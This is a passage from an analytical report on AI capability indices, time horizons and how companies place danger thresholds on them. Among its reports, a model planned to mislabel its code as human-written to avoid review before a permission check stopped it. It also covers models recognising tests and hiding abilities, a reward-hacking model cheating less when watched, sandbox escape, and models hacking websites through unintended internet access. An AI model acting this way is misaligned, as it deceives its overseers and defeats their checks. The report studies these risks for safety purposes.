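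Noise affected detection time far more than the size of the change did. Raising the noise from half its normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long on average, whereas the method detected a fourfold acceleration only slightly sooner than a twofold one. The real break in 2024, at 1.95 times, was just below the factor of two that Ho and colleagues required for an alarm.

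The evidence for a speed-up in 2024 is still stronger than a single alarm, because models released over more than two years since then have stayed on the steeper line. The evidence for a further speed-up in late 2026 is much weaker. Bogaart and colleagues note that AI's contributions to AI research could be accelerating progress, but they treat Claude Fable 5.2's score as just one data point.

### Did the benchmarks change instead?

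The essay on measuring AI offers an alternative explanation for the break. Reasoning models arrived in 2024 together with many new benchmarks, most of them on mathematics, programming and multi-step problems, which reasoning models do best. The new benchmarks also separate models more sharply, with slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as those of earlier ones. The index may therefore have started measuring a different mix of skills just as models improved most at those skills.

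The ECI equation allows for steeper slopes, so they do not create a false speed-up on their own. But the equation also assumes that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape and measures the same underlying ability. If either assumption fails, a change in the benchmarks can look like a change in the models.

METR's tasks may have a similar problem. About a quarter of them are very short software actions, and most of the rest are longer tasks that consist of many such actions. A model that gets each action right 90% of the time will complete ten in a row 35% of the time. At 95%, it will complete them 60% of the time. A small improvement in reliability therefore raises scores on long tasks much more than on short ones. Models' total scores started to rise faster at around 25%, which is about where frontier models could already do the short actions and further gains came from the longer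 tasks. If so, the ECI and the time horizon would have sped up together because they share a flaw, and their agreement would add little evidence that the speed-up was real.

Some of Epoch AI's results fit this explanation. WeirdML, which showed no acceleration, is a single benchmark with a fairly shallow slope, so no steeper benchmarks were added partway through. Epoch AI's mathematics index, which did accelerate, combines one older benchmark with newer, steeper ones. But the essay calls this evidence far from conclusive, and the WeirdML result also fits Epoch AI's explanation that recent training has not focused on that kind of task.

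Under both explanations, models began to improve faster at programming and mathematics in 2024. The explanations differ on whether this was a speed-up in general capability. The difference matters for danger thresholds because faster progress in programming would bring a hacking threshold closer under either explanation, but would be much weaker evidence about a threshold that depends on persuading or deceiving people.

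A broad, fixed benchmark would settle the question better than an index whose contents keep changing, such as Epoch AI's ECI. In July 2026, Bogaart and colleagues reported that Epoch AI had started tracking 22 more benchmarks in just over a month, and that 7 of the latest additions feed into the ECI.

### Models the public does not see

Release dates can be a poor guide to when a capability first existed. OpenAI released o1 on 17 December 2024 and announced o3 three days later, but did not release o3 until April 2025. OpenAI already had some version of o3 by the week it released o1, yet the record of leads shows o1 on top for 98 days, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro between it and o3. The record can also miss a model completely. Epoch AI's July list included an early version of Claude Mythos Preview but gave it no ECI score, so the list could not show how far that model departed from the trend.

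However, a developer that tested checkpoints from partway through training might find a model in the deceptive-but-weak window even if no public model ever landed there. Outsiders would learn of it only if the developer told them.

Release records can put a rough limit on how wide a window the public frontier could have skipped. The largest step between record-holders in the September data, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-mini, was 6.6 points, with an interval from 3.0 to 8.0. A 10-point window anywhere between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5 would very probably have contained at least one record-holder, but models could have skipped a 3-point window more than once. Checking whether they did requires knowing where the window begins and ends on the index, which release records don't show.

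## How danger thresholds are defined and placed on a scale

Most danger thresholds begin as a sentence in a company's safety policy, and few come with a position on any capability index. Someone has to connect that sentence to a test before the threshold can be placed on the same scale as a model.

### How companies word their thresholds

A threshold can name an ability, a rate of progress, a comparison with human experts, a test score or a length of task. Examples of all five appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, from April, and in the card that Anthropic published in September for Claude Mythos 5.1:

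| Type | Anthropic's wording or mark | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Can "significantly help" people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic acts as if its strongest models have crossed it |
| Rate of progress | "Dramatic acceleration" of AI progress through automated research, such as a doubling | Not crossed |
| Comparison with experts | Can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost | Not crossed |
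| Test score | Above 0.80 on two long virology tasks | Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Task length | A result on a research task equivalent to 40 hours of human work | Mythos Preview reached it on two of three tasks |

Only the top three rows are thresholds in Anthropic's policy. The scores and hours are marks that help the company judge whether a model has reached a threshold, but passing a mark does not prove that it has. For example, Mythos 5.1 passed the virology mark, but Anthropic concludes only that the model may have the ability in the first row.

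A threshold defined by describing an ability is hard to tie to a number, and companies can change the description. Anthropic has a separate threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which it originally defined as the ability to "significantly help" people trying to make them. In April, Anthropic conceded that on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already met this definition, simply because they make people more productive. The company has since raised the threshold by changing the wording to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company accepts in its August 2026 risk report that its models may give people trying to make such weapons significant uplift, but finds that the models do not meet the new threshold.

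thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects companies to rewrite a threshold that a harmless model has technically crossed, and to act on a dangerous model even if it has technically crossed nothing. If so, what counts in practice is a company's judgment of danger, and the published wording only approximates it. Anyone who places a worded threshold on a scale should at least give the date of the wording.

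A test score depends on how people run the test. When Anthropic updated a set of virology questions to suit newer models' settings, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not consider differences of this size meaningful.

The hours in the last row are converted from scores on a task of making code run faster, where a fourfold speed-up counts as one hour of human work, a 200-fold speed-up as eight hours and a 300-fold one as 40. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a 190-fold speed-up with standard supporting software, just under the eight-hour mark, and a 427-fold speed-up with experimental software, well past the 40-hour mark. The eight-hour and 40-hour marks are 2.3 doublings apart, so changing the software made a bigger difference on this task than the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 made on METR's scale.

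METR also used task length in its judgment of Claude Mythos 5, which it tested before release. In a passage that Anthropic quotes, METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research for "frontier projects spanning multiple weeks". Two working weeks are 80 hours, 2.3 doublings above the 16 hours at which METR's task suite stops being reliable. METR ran only 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's ability, so it also relied on trends and on information from Anthropic.

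### Treating a danger test as one more benchmark

The ECI equation offers a direct way to place a threshold. One adds the danger test to the pool of benchmarks, estimates its difficulty D and slope α from the models that have taken it, and chooses the score p at which the danger begins. The threshold then lies at

C = D + ln(p/(1 − p))/α

If the danger begins at a score of 50%, the threshold equals the test's difficulty. If it begins at a higher score, the threshold is further up the scale, by an amount that depends on the slope.

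CoBench, an internal test that Anthropic described in its August report, consists of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. A model's score is the share of problems whose root cause it can diagnose. According to thezvi, Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased model that the company calls Model 2 scored 62.8%.

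In log-odds, Model 2's score of 62.8% is 0.52 and the 85% threshold is 1.73, a gap of 1.21. That gap is about 15 index points if CoBench's slope is as shallow as WeirdML's, and about 6 if it is as steep as ARC-AGI's. At 14 points a year, the threshold could be about thirteen months away in the first case and five in the second.

The models' own results are not enough to determine the slope. Model 2 is about 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's internal index and scored much higher on CoBench. That pair alone implies a very steep slope, with the threshold less than 4 points above Model 2. But Mythos 5 is about 2.4 points above Mythos Preview on the index and scored lower on CoBench, which implies a negative slope. This happened even though Anthropic had removed the tasks that Mythos Preview could do reliably, which should have lowered that model's score relative to the others.

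The 85% mark is uncertain too. No model can yet replace Anthropic's researchers, so nobody has seen what such a model would score.

### The Cyber-ECI

There are many more tests for hacking, and Epoch AI has used them to build the best worked example of this method. The general ECI includes almost none of these tests, so Epoch AI adds 34 cyber benchmarks and refits the whole index with its older least-squares method. It then re-estimates each model's capability from its cyber scores alone, as it does for mathematics and software engineering.

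Some tests needed a correction first. ExploitGym, for example, tests whether a model can use each of 898 real software vulnerabilities to run code of its choice. Its creators estimated that only 60–70% of the vulnerabilities allow this, so Epoch AI treats 65% as full marks and counts a raw score of 40% as 62%. Without the correction, a model that succeeded wherever possible would appear to have failed about a third of the test.

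Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) used about fifteen cyber benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). If the trend rises 14 points a year, as the general index does, seven months is about 8 points, and the interval is 3.5 to 15 points. The jump is very probably real, but the top of the interval is about four times the bottom, so its size is uncertain.

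These figures are for the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to its partners in April. An earlier internal checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5, which helps explain why some people thought the model's reputation was exaggerated. They had seen results for the weaker version, or scores on tests that both models had nearly saturated. The two versions differed by roughly four months of progress, or 5 points. That is more than twice the median step between record-holders, so anyone who places "Claude Mythos Preview" on a scale has to specify the checkpoint.

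The Cyber-ECI mostly measures exploit development, which means turning a known weakness into a working attack. An attacker also has to find the weakness, and Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for that. Real-world evidence on finding weaknesses is hard to interpret. As Mythos Preview came into use, serious vulnerabilities reported for 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

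The index gives each cyber test a difficulty, but people still have to choose which test marks the danger threshold. One candidate is a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. Anthropic notes that such simulations often lack active defenders and security tools, so completing one shows only that a model could attack small, weakly protected networks. A threshold for attacks on well-defended networks would be higher by an unknown amount.

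### A threshold defined by speed

Anthropic's threshold for automated research cannot have a difficulty in this sense because it is defined by how fast capability rises, not how high it is. Anthropic describes it as compressing roughly two years of progress in AI research into one. The speedup must come from AI rather than from hiring more people or buying more chips.

Anthropic built its own version of the index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), to look for an acceleration. It fits about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks in one calculation. The models come mostly from Epoch AI's public data, while the benchmarks are mostly internal. Few models and tests link the internal and public results, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with ECI scores. Anthropic then fitted two straight lines to the models that had each raised Anthropic's own record, much as Ho and colleagues had done. The slope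 ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one, so it would be 2 if the pace of progress had doubled.

With Mythos Preview included, the slope ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models marked the break between the lines. A single jump could produce most of that spread. In its card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic put the trend up to Opus 4.6 at about 13.6 AECI points a year, based on eight models, and Mythos Preview at about 5.8 points above it. Suppose that capability had followed that line exactly until the jump, and that the second line simply joins the break to Mythos Preview:

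| Time from the break to Mythos Preview | Gain on the old trend | Gain with the jump | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.3 points | 8.1 points | 3.6 |
| 4 months | 4.5 points | 10.3 points | 2.3 |
| 6 months | 6.8 points | 12.6 points | 1.9 |

In this example, the ratio is above 2 whenever the break comes less than about five months before the jump. The slope ratio therefore can't distinguish a lasting doubling of pace from a one-off gain of 5.8 points.

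The size of the jump is also uncertain. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score has wide error bars, and Anthropic found that the bend varied significantly when it changed the data or the method.

### Anthropic's four reasons

Anthropic nevertheless decided that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. It gave four reasons for thinking the bend did not come from AI doubling the pace of research.

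The most direct is that the gains came from human researchers. Anthropic interviewed the researchers, who confirmed that they made the advances without significant help from the models of the time. Outsiders cannot check this because the company keeps the research secret, though it gave external reviewers some more detail. The interviews also covered only the gains Anthropic could identify, and AI might have added a little to many other parts of the work.

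Anthropic also points out that the index reflects the effects of earlier models. If AI did cause the bend, the models responsible were the ones that helped build Mythos Preview, and Mythos Preview's own effect would appear only in later models. That is correct, but it also means that the index cannot show that Mythos Preview is below the threshold. Anthropic wants the threshold to take effect early in a feedback loop between AI and AI research, which is difficult with a measure that lags by a generation.

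Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this speeds up overall progress by less than a factor of two, because research also needs computing power to test ideas. Doubling the pace would take an uplift roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold. If progress grows as a fixed power of researchers' output, this implies an exponent of about 0.19, and a fourfold uplift speeds up progress by about 30%. But if the exponent were 0.5, a fourfold uplift would double the pace. The conclusion that progress less than doubles therefore depends heavily on the exponent, and Anthropic gives no figure for it.

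When Anthropic followed up on early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions, it found the contributions were smaller than first claimed. In some cases, what looked like independent discovery was the model reliably carrying out a person's plan. Anthropic acknowledges that checking only the positive claims introduces some bias, since it would miss contributions that nobody had noticed.

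Anthropic calls its four reasons independent, but three of them rely on what its own employees believe AI contributed. Published figures don't offer much of a check on those beliefs. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025, but the pace of progress clearly did not rise in proportion.

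The main reason for the decision was staff experience with the model, rather than any of the four. Anthropic's staff had used it extensively, and the official in charge of the policy judged that it did not seem close to replacing research staff, especially senior ones. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three more months of work on its supporting software. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it questioned the respondents further, but it did not do so. Further questions might also have changed the sceptics' minds.

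In May, METR published *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which examined the company's case for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR argued that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

### What later models added

If Mythos Preview had marked the start of a faster trend, later models should have scored increasingly far above the old trend line. Claude Opus 4.7 was only about 1 point above it. This is weak evidence against a faster trend, because Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview and did not advance the company's frontier.

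In June, Anthropic put Mythos 5 at 161.29 AECI points (95% interval 157.32 to 165.39), up from 158.91 for Mythos Preview two months earlier. This gain of 2.4 points matches the old trend almost exactly. Doubling the pace would have added only about 2.3 points more, which is well within the error bars. Anthropic's conclusion that progress was not accelerating further is reasonable, but the data are too noisy to rule out a doubling over such a short period.

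In September, Anthropic estimated Mythos 5.1 at 161.98, with an interval from 158.20 to 169.00. That is 3.1 points above Mythos Preview after five months, whereas the old trend would have added 5.7. Anthropic refits the index for each card, so subtracting scores from different cards is slightly inaccurate, but the three models together look more like one jump than a lasting doubling of pace.

In its August risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low but was less confident in this than before, partly because it saw early signs of possible acceleration. It also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes this increase to recent cybersecurity incidents.

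According to thezvi, Anthropic treats a doubling of pace as an early warning of a much more extreme danger, in which AI research speeds itself up until it delivers an "effective scaleup" of 10³ to 10¹⁰ times within a year. The warning may not come very early. If "effective scaleup" refers to effective compute, and effective compute already grows thirtyfold a year, doubling the pace on a logarithmic scale gives 900-fold growth (30 × 30), which is almost 10³. If effective compute grows only tenfold a year, a doubled pace gives 100-fold growth, which leaves a wider gap between the warning and the danger.

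### Putting people on the scale

Thresholds that compare models with experts would be easier to place if human skill levels had positions on the index. In principle, people could take the same benchmarks as models, and the equation would then give a capability estimate for an "average virologist" or "senior researcher" in the same units.

Where an expert falls on the scale depends on the test. On the virology questions, experts averaged 22% and Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. Ignoring the effect of guessing, the difference in log-odds is 1.58, which puts the average expert 8 points below the model using ARC-AGI's slope and 20 points below it using WeirdML's. Yet when experts worked with Mythos 5.1 on weapons scenarios, none rated it equal to a world-leading specialist. Anthropic found the model's original ideas weak, its strategic judgment poor and some of its errors hard for non-experts to catch.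 An expert could therefore be far below the model on questions with known answers but above it on open-ended work.

Percentiles have a similar problem, because they rank results without measuring how far apart they are. In a test of designing and predicting RNA sequences, Anthropic compared models with 57 skilled people and set one mark at the 75th percentile and another at the best human result. The distance between those marks depends on who took part, and a stronger group would have raised both.

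An index with a separate axis for each kind of skill could show how the profiles of people and models differ. It would need enough tests on every axis, taken by both people and models, and the axes that matter most for danger, such as judgment and persuasion, have the fewest. Users would also have to decide how much strength on one axis makes up for weakness on another. For a threshold such as replacing a research team, there may be no fixed answer, because a single missing skill can block the whole job.

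### What places the edges of the window

The threshold in Anthropic's policy that is closest to the lower edge of the deceptive-but-weak window is the one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Anthropic decided that this applies to Mythos Preview and to some earlier models. But the threshold also requires that such a system could plausibly cause a large and irreversible increase in the likelihood of a later global catastrophe. It therefore combines the window's two edges, the ability to deceive and the ability to contribute to irreversible harm. It also depends on how much access people give the model, which no capability score includes.

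Tests of covert ability come closer to measuring the lower edge alone. They include SHADE-Arena and Minimal-LinuxBench, which Anthropic uses to estimate how well a model could evade monitoring. Mythos 5 did worse than Mythos Preview on both, although it had a higher AECI score. It came close to Mythos Preview's results only after Anthropic had optimised its instructions or trained it on successful attempts. Mythos 5.1 showed somewhat stronger covert abilities than earlier models. The three models' AECI scores are too close to establish much about the long-term relationship, but the results show that a higher general score need not bring a greater ability to deceive.

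Incidents in ordinary use show that models can be willing to mislead people, mostly to finish a task. In one case, Mythos 5's own notes included an instruction to label its code as a person's work, because code written by an AI needed a second reviewer. The model planned to do so, but a permission check stopped it. Anthropic's monitoring found no long-term strategic deception. Such cases give the kind of warning the window is supposed to allow, but they can't show how well a model would deceive if it tried hard.

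A model may also detect when people are testing it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in a test more often than earlier models did. The company thinks this is unlikely to have seriously undermined its conclusions, partly because it also ran tests in real working environments, which the model seems less able to distinguish from ordinary use. Anthropic expects the problem to grow.

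An experiment described by thezvi shows that a model's behavior can depend on whether it recognizes that it is being tested. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to exploit flaws in how its trainers scored its work. When the researchers presented a task as a test for this behavior, the model cheated significantly less and often explained in its reasoning that it was expected to hold back. The version without this training behaved about the same either way.

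Placing a threshold by fitting a curve would not work if models hid their abilities on tests. The ECI equation assumes that expected scores rise with capability, but scores on a deception test might rise at first and then fall as models become good enough to recognise the test and hide what they can do. A low score could then come from either a weak model or a very capable one, and a fitted curve could put the threshold's lower edge too high. thezvi thinks Anthropic is probably right, for now, that its models lack strong covert abilities, but doubts the evidence because most of it comes from tests, where models could hide those abilities.

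Evidence about the upper edge is fragmentary. External testers found that an early version of Mythos Preview could escape from a badly configured sandbox, an isolated environment for running a model safely, but could not find a new way out of a properly configured and updated one. In August, Anthropic argued that it would probably detect and stop a model that copied itself outside the company or ran inside it without permission. thezvi was not convinced, noting that models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs and hacked real websites in three incidents before a review found this. Because the upper edge depends on defences, weaknesses like this lower it even if the models' capability stays the same.

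No published scale places both edges of the window. The AECI allows at most a rough estimate of the window's minimum width. If Mythos Preview was already past the lower edge and Mythos 5.1 has not reached the upper one, the window would be at least as wide as the 3-point distance between the two models. However, the intervals around their scores overlap so much that the true distance could be zero.

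## Errors in carrying a threshold from one scale to another

A developer worried about models that can do a week of skilled work on their own can state that threshold as a task length. But new models often get an ECI score long before they get a time horizon. In mid-2026, for example, METR listed no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Checking whether such a model has crossed the threshold requires converting between hours and index points, and the conversion adds its own errors.

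### From index points to hours

Ho and colleagues published the main conversion. They took the models that had both a capability estimate and a time horizon, chose about 60% of them at random, and fitted a straight line that predicts the logarithm of the horizon from capability. They tested the line on the other 40%, where it gave the R² of 0.85 mentioned earlier. In minutes, the line is

time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

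Here C is capability on the paper's own scale, and exp(x) is e raised to the power x. Each increase of 0.19 in C, or about 4.5 ECI points, doubles the horizon. This is close to the rule of thumb of 5 points per doubling that Epoch AI gave when it launched the index.

For 2025 models, the formula comes fairly close to METR's measurements. It gives 37 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR put at around 50, and 108 minutes for o3, which METR put at 92. For GPT-5 it gives 181 minutes, which is between METR's first published figure of 137 and its figure of 214 after it changed its tasks.

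The index also predicts horizons better than most single benchmarks. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had an R² of 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. The other 20 shared fewer than five models with METR's data. SWE-bench Verified tests programming, as most of METR's tasks do, yet its R² was negative, meaning that guessing the average horizon for every model would have been more accurate. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models, and Ho and colleagues warn that high correlations are easy to get with so few.

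The R² of 0.85 is mostly evidence about the long trend, and much weaker evidence about single steps. Capability and time horizons both rose over the same years, and any two quantities that do so will be strongly correlated. For example, the formula gives GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 the same horizon because their ECI scores are equal, but METR measured a longer one for Opus 4.5.

### Placing a 40-hour threshold

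Suppose the developer sets its threshold at a 50% time horizon of 40 hours, or one working week. Forty hours is 2,400 minutes, and the natural logarithm of 2,400 is 7.78. Turning the formula round gives

C = (7.78 + 4.58)/3.69 = 3.35

which is 0.70 above GPT-5's 2.65.

To express this as an ECI score, one has to know which model is fixed at 130. Anthropic released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one in June 2024 and a better one in October, and Ho and colleagues put them at 1.81 and 1.97. The choice changes the size of an index point:

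| Version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet set to 130 | ECI points per unit of C | 40-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 23.8 | 167 |
| October 2024 | 29.4 | 171 |

Epoch AI uses the June version, so 167 is the right answer, but it is easy to use the October version by mistake. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistical consultant's post, Anthropic set the October version to 130 in the first chart of its internal index, the AECI, and corrected this in its next system card.

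GPT-6 Astra scores 169, between the two values. The formula puts its horizon at about 57 hours, past the threshold, but a developer that compared its score with the wrongly anchored 171 would conclude that the model was still below the threshold. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 174, above both values, and the formula puts its horizon at 124 hours.

The rule of thumb gives much the same numbers. A horizon of 40 hours is 4.1 doublings above GPT-5's original horizon of 137 minutes, which puts the threshold at 171, counting 5 points per doubling. It is 3.5 doublings above the revised horizon of 214 minutes, which lowers the threshold to 167. The difference comes entirely from METR's change to its set of tasks, since GPT-5 and the 40-hour threshold stayed the same.

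### How wide the range becomes

An R² of 0.85 leaves 15% of the variation in log horizons unexplained. The size of the resulting error depends on how widely the models' horizons were spread. If they were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from GPT-4's 4 minutes to GPT-5's 137, the formula's estimates would typically be off by a factor of 1.5, and nine in ten would be within a factor of 1.9. A factor of 1.9 is about 4 points on the index, so the scatter alone would give the 40-hour threshold a range of about 162 to 171.

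This calculation treats the fitted line as exact. Ho and colleagues had roughly 26 models to work with, so they must have fitted the line to about 16. With so few models, the slope of 3.69 has a standard error of about 0.4, and an error in the slope has a larger effect further from the middle of the data. At 40 hours, it adds slightly more uncertainty than the scatter does. Together, the slope error and the scatter give a range of 160 to 174, or about 7 points on either side.

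At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that range covers a full year of progress. Every record-holder from Claude Fable 5, at 162.5, to Claude Fable 5.2, at 174, lies within it. So the formula can support the claim that frontier models crossed a 40-hour threshold around 2026, but it cannot identify which model did. Including the intervals around the models' own scores would add to this uncertainty.

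### Which way each error pushes

Some errors shift the converted threshold in a consistent direction, and a developer that knows the direction can at least tell whether the conversion is cautious. Each row of the table differs from the example in one choice. The first row uses the same assumed spread of horizons as above, and the two rows for other success rates use the slopes of METR's fitted curves.

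| Change to the conversion | 40-hour threshold moves from 167 to |
|---|---|
| Predict capability from horizon, instead of horizon from capability | 162 |
| Draw the line through METR's revised horizons for GPT-4 and GPT-5 | 165 |
| Assume METR's human times are too short, or too long, by a factor of 2.3 | 161 or 172 |
| Require 80% success | 178 to 182 |
| Require only 10% success | 149 |
| Measure hours on WeirdML's tasks instead of METR's | 158 |

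The error in the first row moves the threshold by a third of a year. Ho and colleagues fitted a line that predicts horizons from capability. To convert 40 hours into an ECI score, one could instead fit a line that predicts capability from horizons. The two lines would be the same only if the correlation were perfect. Each regression pulls its predictions towards the average, because an extreme value on one scale is partly luck and tends to go with a less extreme value on the other. Inverting the published formula ignores this pull, so a threshold beyond the existing models looks further off than it would in a direct prediction. Errors in the capability scores also make it look further off, because they flatten the published line.

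#### Beyond the fitted models

The strongest models in the original fit had horizons of two or three hours, so a 40-hour threshold lies about four doublings past the data, and the line may not stay straight that far. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where models of 2023 and 2024 gained several doublings with little extra capability. A line fitted partly to those models is too steep for longer tasks and puts the threshold too low on the capability scale, which makes danger look closer than it is.

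This effect does not appear in later data. The steps from o3 to GPT-5 and from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 came to a little under 4 points per doubling. They would have come to more than 4.5 if the line had been too steep. Either the effect is small at these lengths or something else has offset it.

Extrapolations quickly become less precise as they get longer. Ho and colleagues extended the trend in capability to October 2028 and converted the result into a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks, which spans 3.5 doublings. Long units are also easy to misread. A work week is 40 hours and a calendar week is 168, a difference of two doublings, or 9 index points. A threshold of "one week" could therefore mean an index score of 167 or 176, and Claude Fable 5.2 is between them.

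#### New kinds of model

The relation between the index and the time horizon depends on what developers train their models to do. If they concentrate on long programming tasks, horizons rise faster than general scores, and models reach 40 hours at a lower ECI than the formula predicts. The conversion then makes the danger threshold look further away than it is. The training of reasoning models may already have had this effect, since it favours programming and mathematics. Epoch AI says only that its rule of thumb held roughly when the index launched.

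Training aimed at the benchmarks would have the opposite effect, raising ECI scores without lengthening the tasks a model can finish. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of this by estimating capability separately from benchmarks that leading developers report and from those they do not. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, or about 3 index points. But random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences of that size, with an average p-value of 0.22, so the result is weak evidence that developers had inflated their scores.

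#### Success rates

Changing the required success rate causes the largest shifts in the table. A developer that wants to know when a model can dependably do a week's work might require 80% success. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 5.5 times its 80% horizon, and Claude Opus 4.6's was about ten times. Requiring 80% therefore raises the threshold by 11 to 15 points, above the score of every model of November 2026. Someone who took the published conversion to describe dependable work would date models' arrival at the threshold about a year too early.

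For a harm that needs only one success in many attempts, the error sets the threshold too high. If a model's success rate declines with task length as gradually as GPT-5's, it needs a 50% horizon of only 2.7 hours to complete a tenth of 40-hour tasks. The threshold then falls to 149 on the index, roughly level with GPT-5. This estimate extrapolates the curve to lengths at which METR had almost no tasks. Repeated attempts also help less than the figure suggests, because models tend to succeed every time on some tasks and never on others. Still, a threshold given in hours without a success rate could fall anywhere in a range of more than 30 index points.

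#### Other tasks and other fields

Nguyen and Fithian formally define a time horizon for a given model on a particular distribution of tasks. A 40-hour threshold therefore can't be placed on the index until the tasks are specified. One independent set of estimates, based on WeirdML, showed about the same growth rate as METR's but horizons almost four times as long. A model with a horizon of about 10 hours on METR's tasks would therefore reach 40 hours by the WeirdML estimates.

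The threshold is probably higher for most work outside benchmarks. METR found that success rates drop substantially when people judge all of a model's work, as a colleague would, instead of running automatic checks. Naam's gap between converted horizons and those inside OpenAI and Google is 33 to 41 times. Taken at face value, it would add more than 20 index points to the threshold, but part of the gap comes from different meanings of human time.

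Errors in METR's figures for how long tasks take humans matter mainly if the tasks share them. ErnestScribbler found that independent errors widen the models' intervals by only 14%, whereas a shared error could move the threshold by as much as the table shows, in an unknown direction.

A general index is most likely to mislead about the models that matter most for a threshold in a single field, which are those specialised in that field. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI score despite being very capable in its field. A model trained mainly for hacking could therefore cross a hacking threshold while its general score was still well below the level matched to that threshold. Even Claude Mythos Preview, which was not a specialised model, had a cyber score about 8 points above the trend.

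#### Thresholds marked by a hard test

The direction of the error is clearer when a threshold is tied to a test instead of a task length. The index tends to overestimate the difficulty of tests that hardly any model can pass, which makes the threshold look further away than it is. The estimated distance shrinks as soon as a few models do well on the test. A forecast made in early 2026 shows how suddenly the estimate can change.

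### Forecasts checked against later measurements

In February 2026, before METR had tested Claude Opus 4.6, a forecaster tried to estimate its time horizon from other benchmarks. He added four newer tests that recent models had taken to Epoch AI's method and refitted the scale. He then related the results to the time horizons of eight models METR had measured since o3, giving the stronger models more weight. People he polled online guessed an average of 7.9 hours for Opus 4.6.

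The first fit put Opus 4.6 far above that, almost entirely because of its score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles and the hardest test in the collection. He did not believe the result. Anthropic had published a score on ARC-AGI-2 but none on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, and he suspected it had picked the benchmarks that suited its model. His own guess was 8.7 hours.

After Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores, including a very high one on ARC-AGI-2, adding this one model to the fit lowered the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 and raised that of SWE-Bench Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro took the lead at 11 hours. Opus 4.6, which had been well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, fell slightly below it, although nobody had retested either model. If a safety policy had used ARC-AGI-2 to mark a threshold, that threshold would have moved closer to every model on the same day.

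METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 was higher than the forecaster's guess, but its interval was so wide that it could hardly have ruled out his guess. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". Checking a forecast against a measurement this noisy can reveal only very large errors.

Earlier forecasts by Epoch AI allow a slightly sharper test. Mordi reported that in December 2025 Epoch AI used the ECI to predict horizons of 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, from a fit with an R² of 0.92. *The Autonomous Frontier* gives METR's measurement for Opus 4.5 as 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from under 2 hours to more than 20, so the prediction was 0.9 doublings too low. GPT-5.2's measured horizon was about 6 hours, 0.8 doublings above its prediction. But METR had switched to its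 new tasks by then, and the switch had raised GPT-5's horizon by more than half, which would explain most of the gap for GPT-5.2. It would not explain the gap for Opus 4.5, which METR had measured with the old tasks.

#### Claude Mythos Preview

In the most ambitious conversion, *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* estimated the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview. It read the AECI scores of Anthropic's models off a chart and fitted a line relating them to the models' log time horizons, with an R² above 0.99 for 50% horizons. The line gave Mythos Preview a horizon of 40.3 hours at 50% success and 5.5 hours at 80%. The post pointed out that METR could not have confirmed the 50% figure, because the longest task in its suite takes 30 hours, though the 80% figure was short enough to measure.

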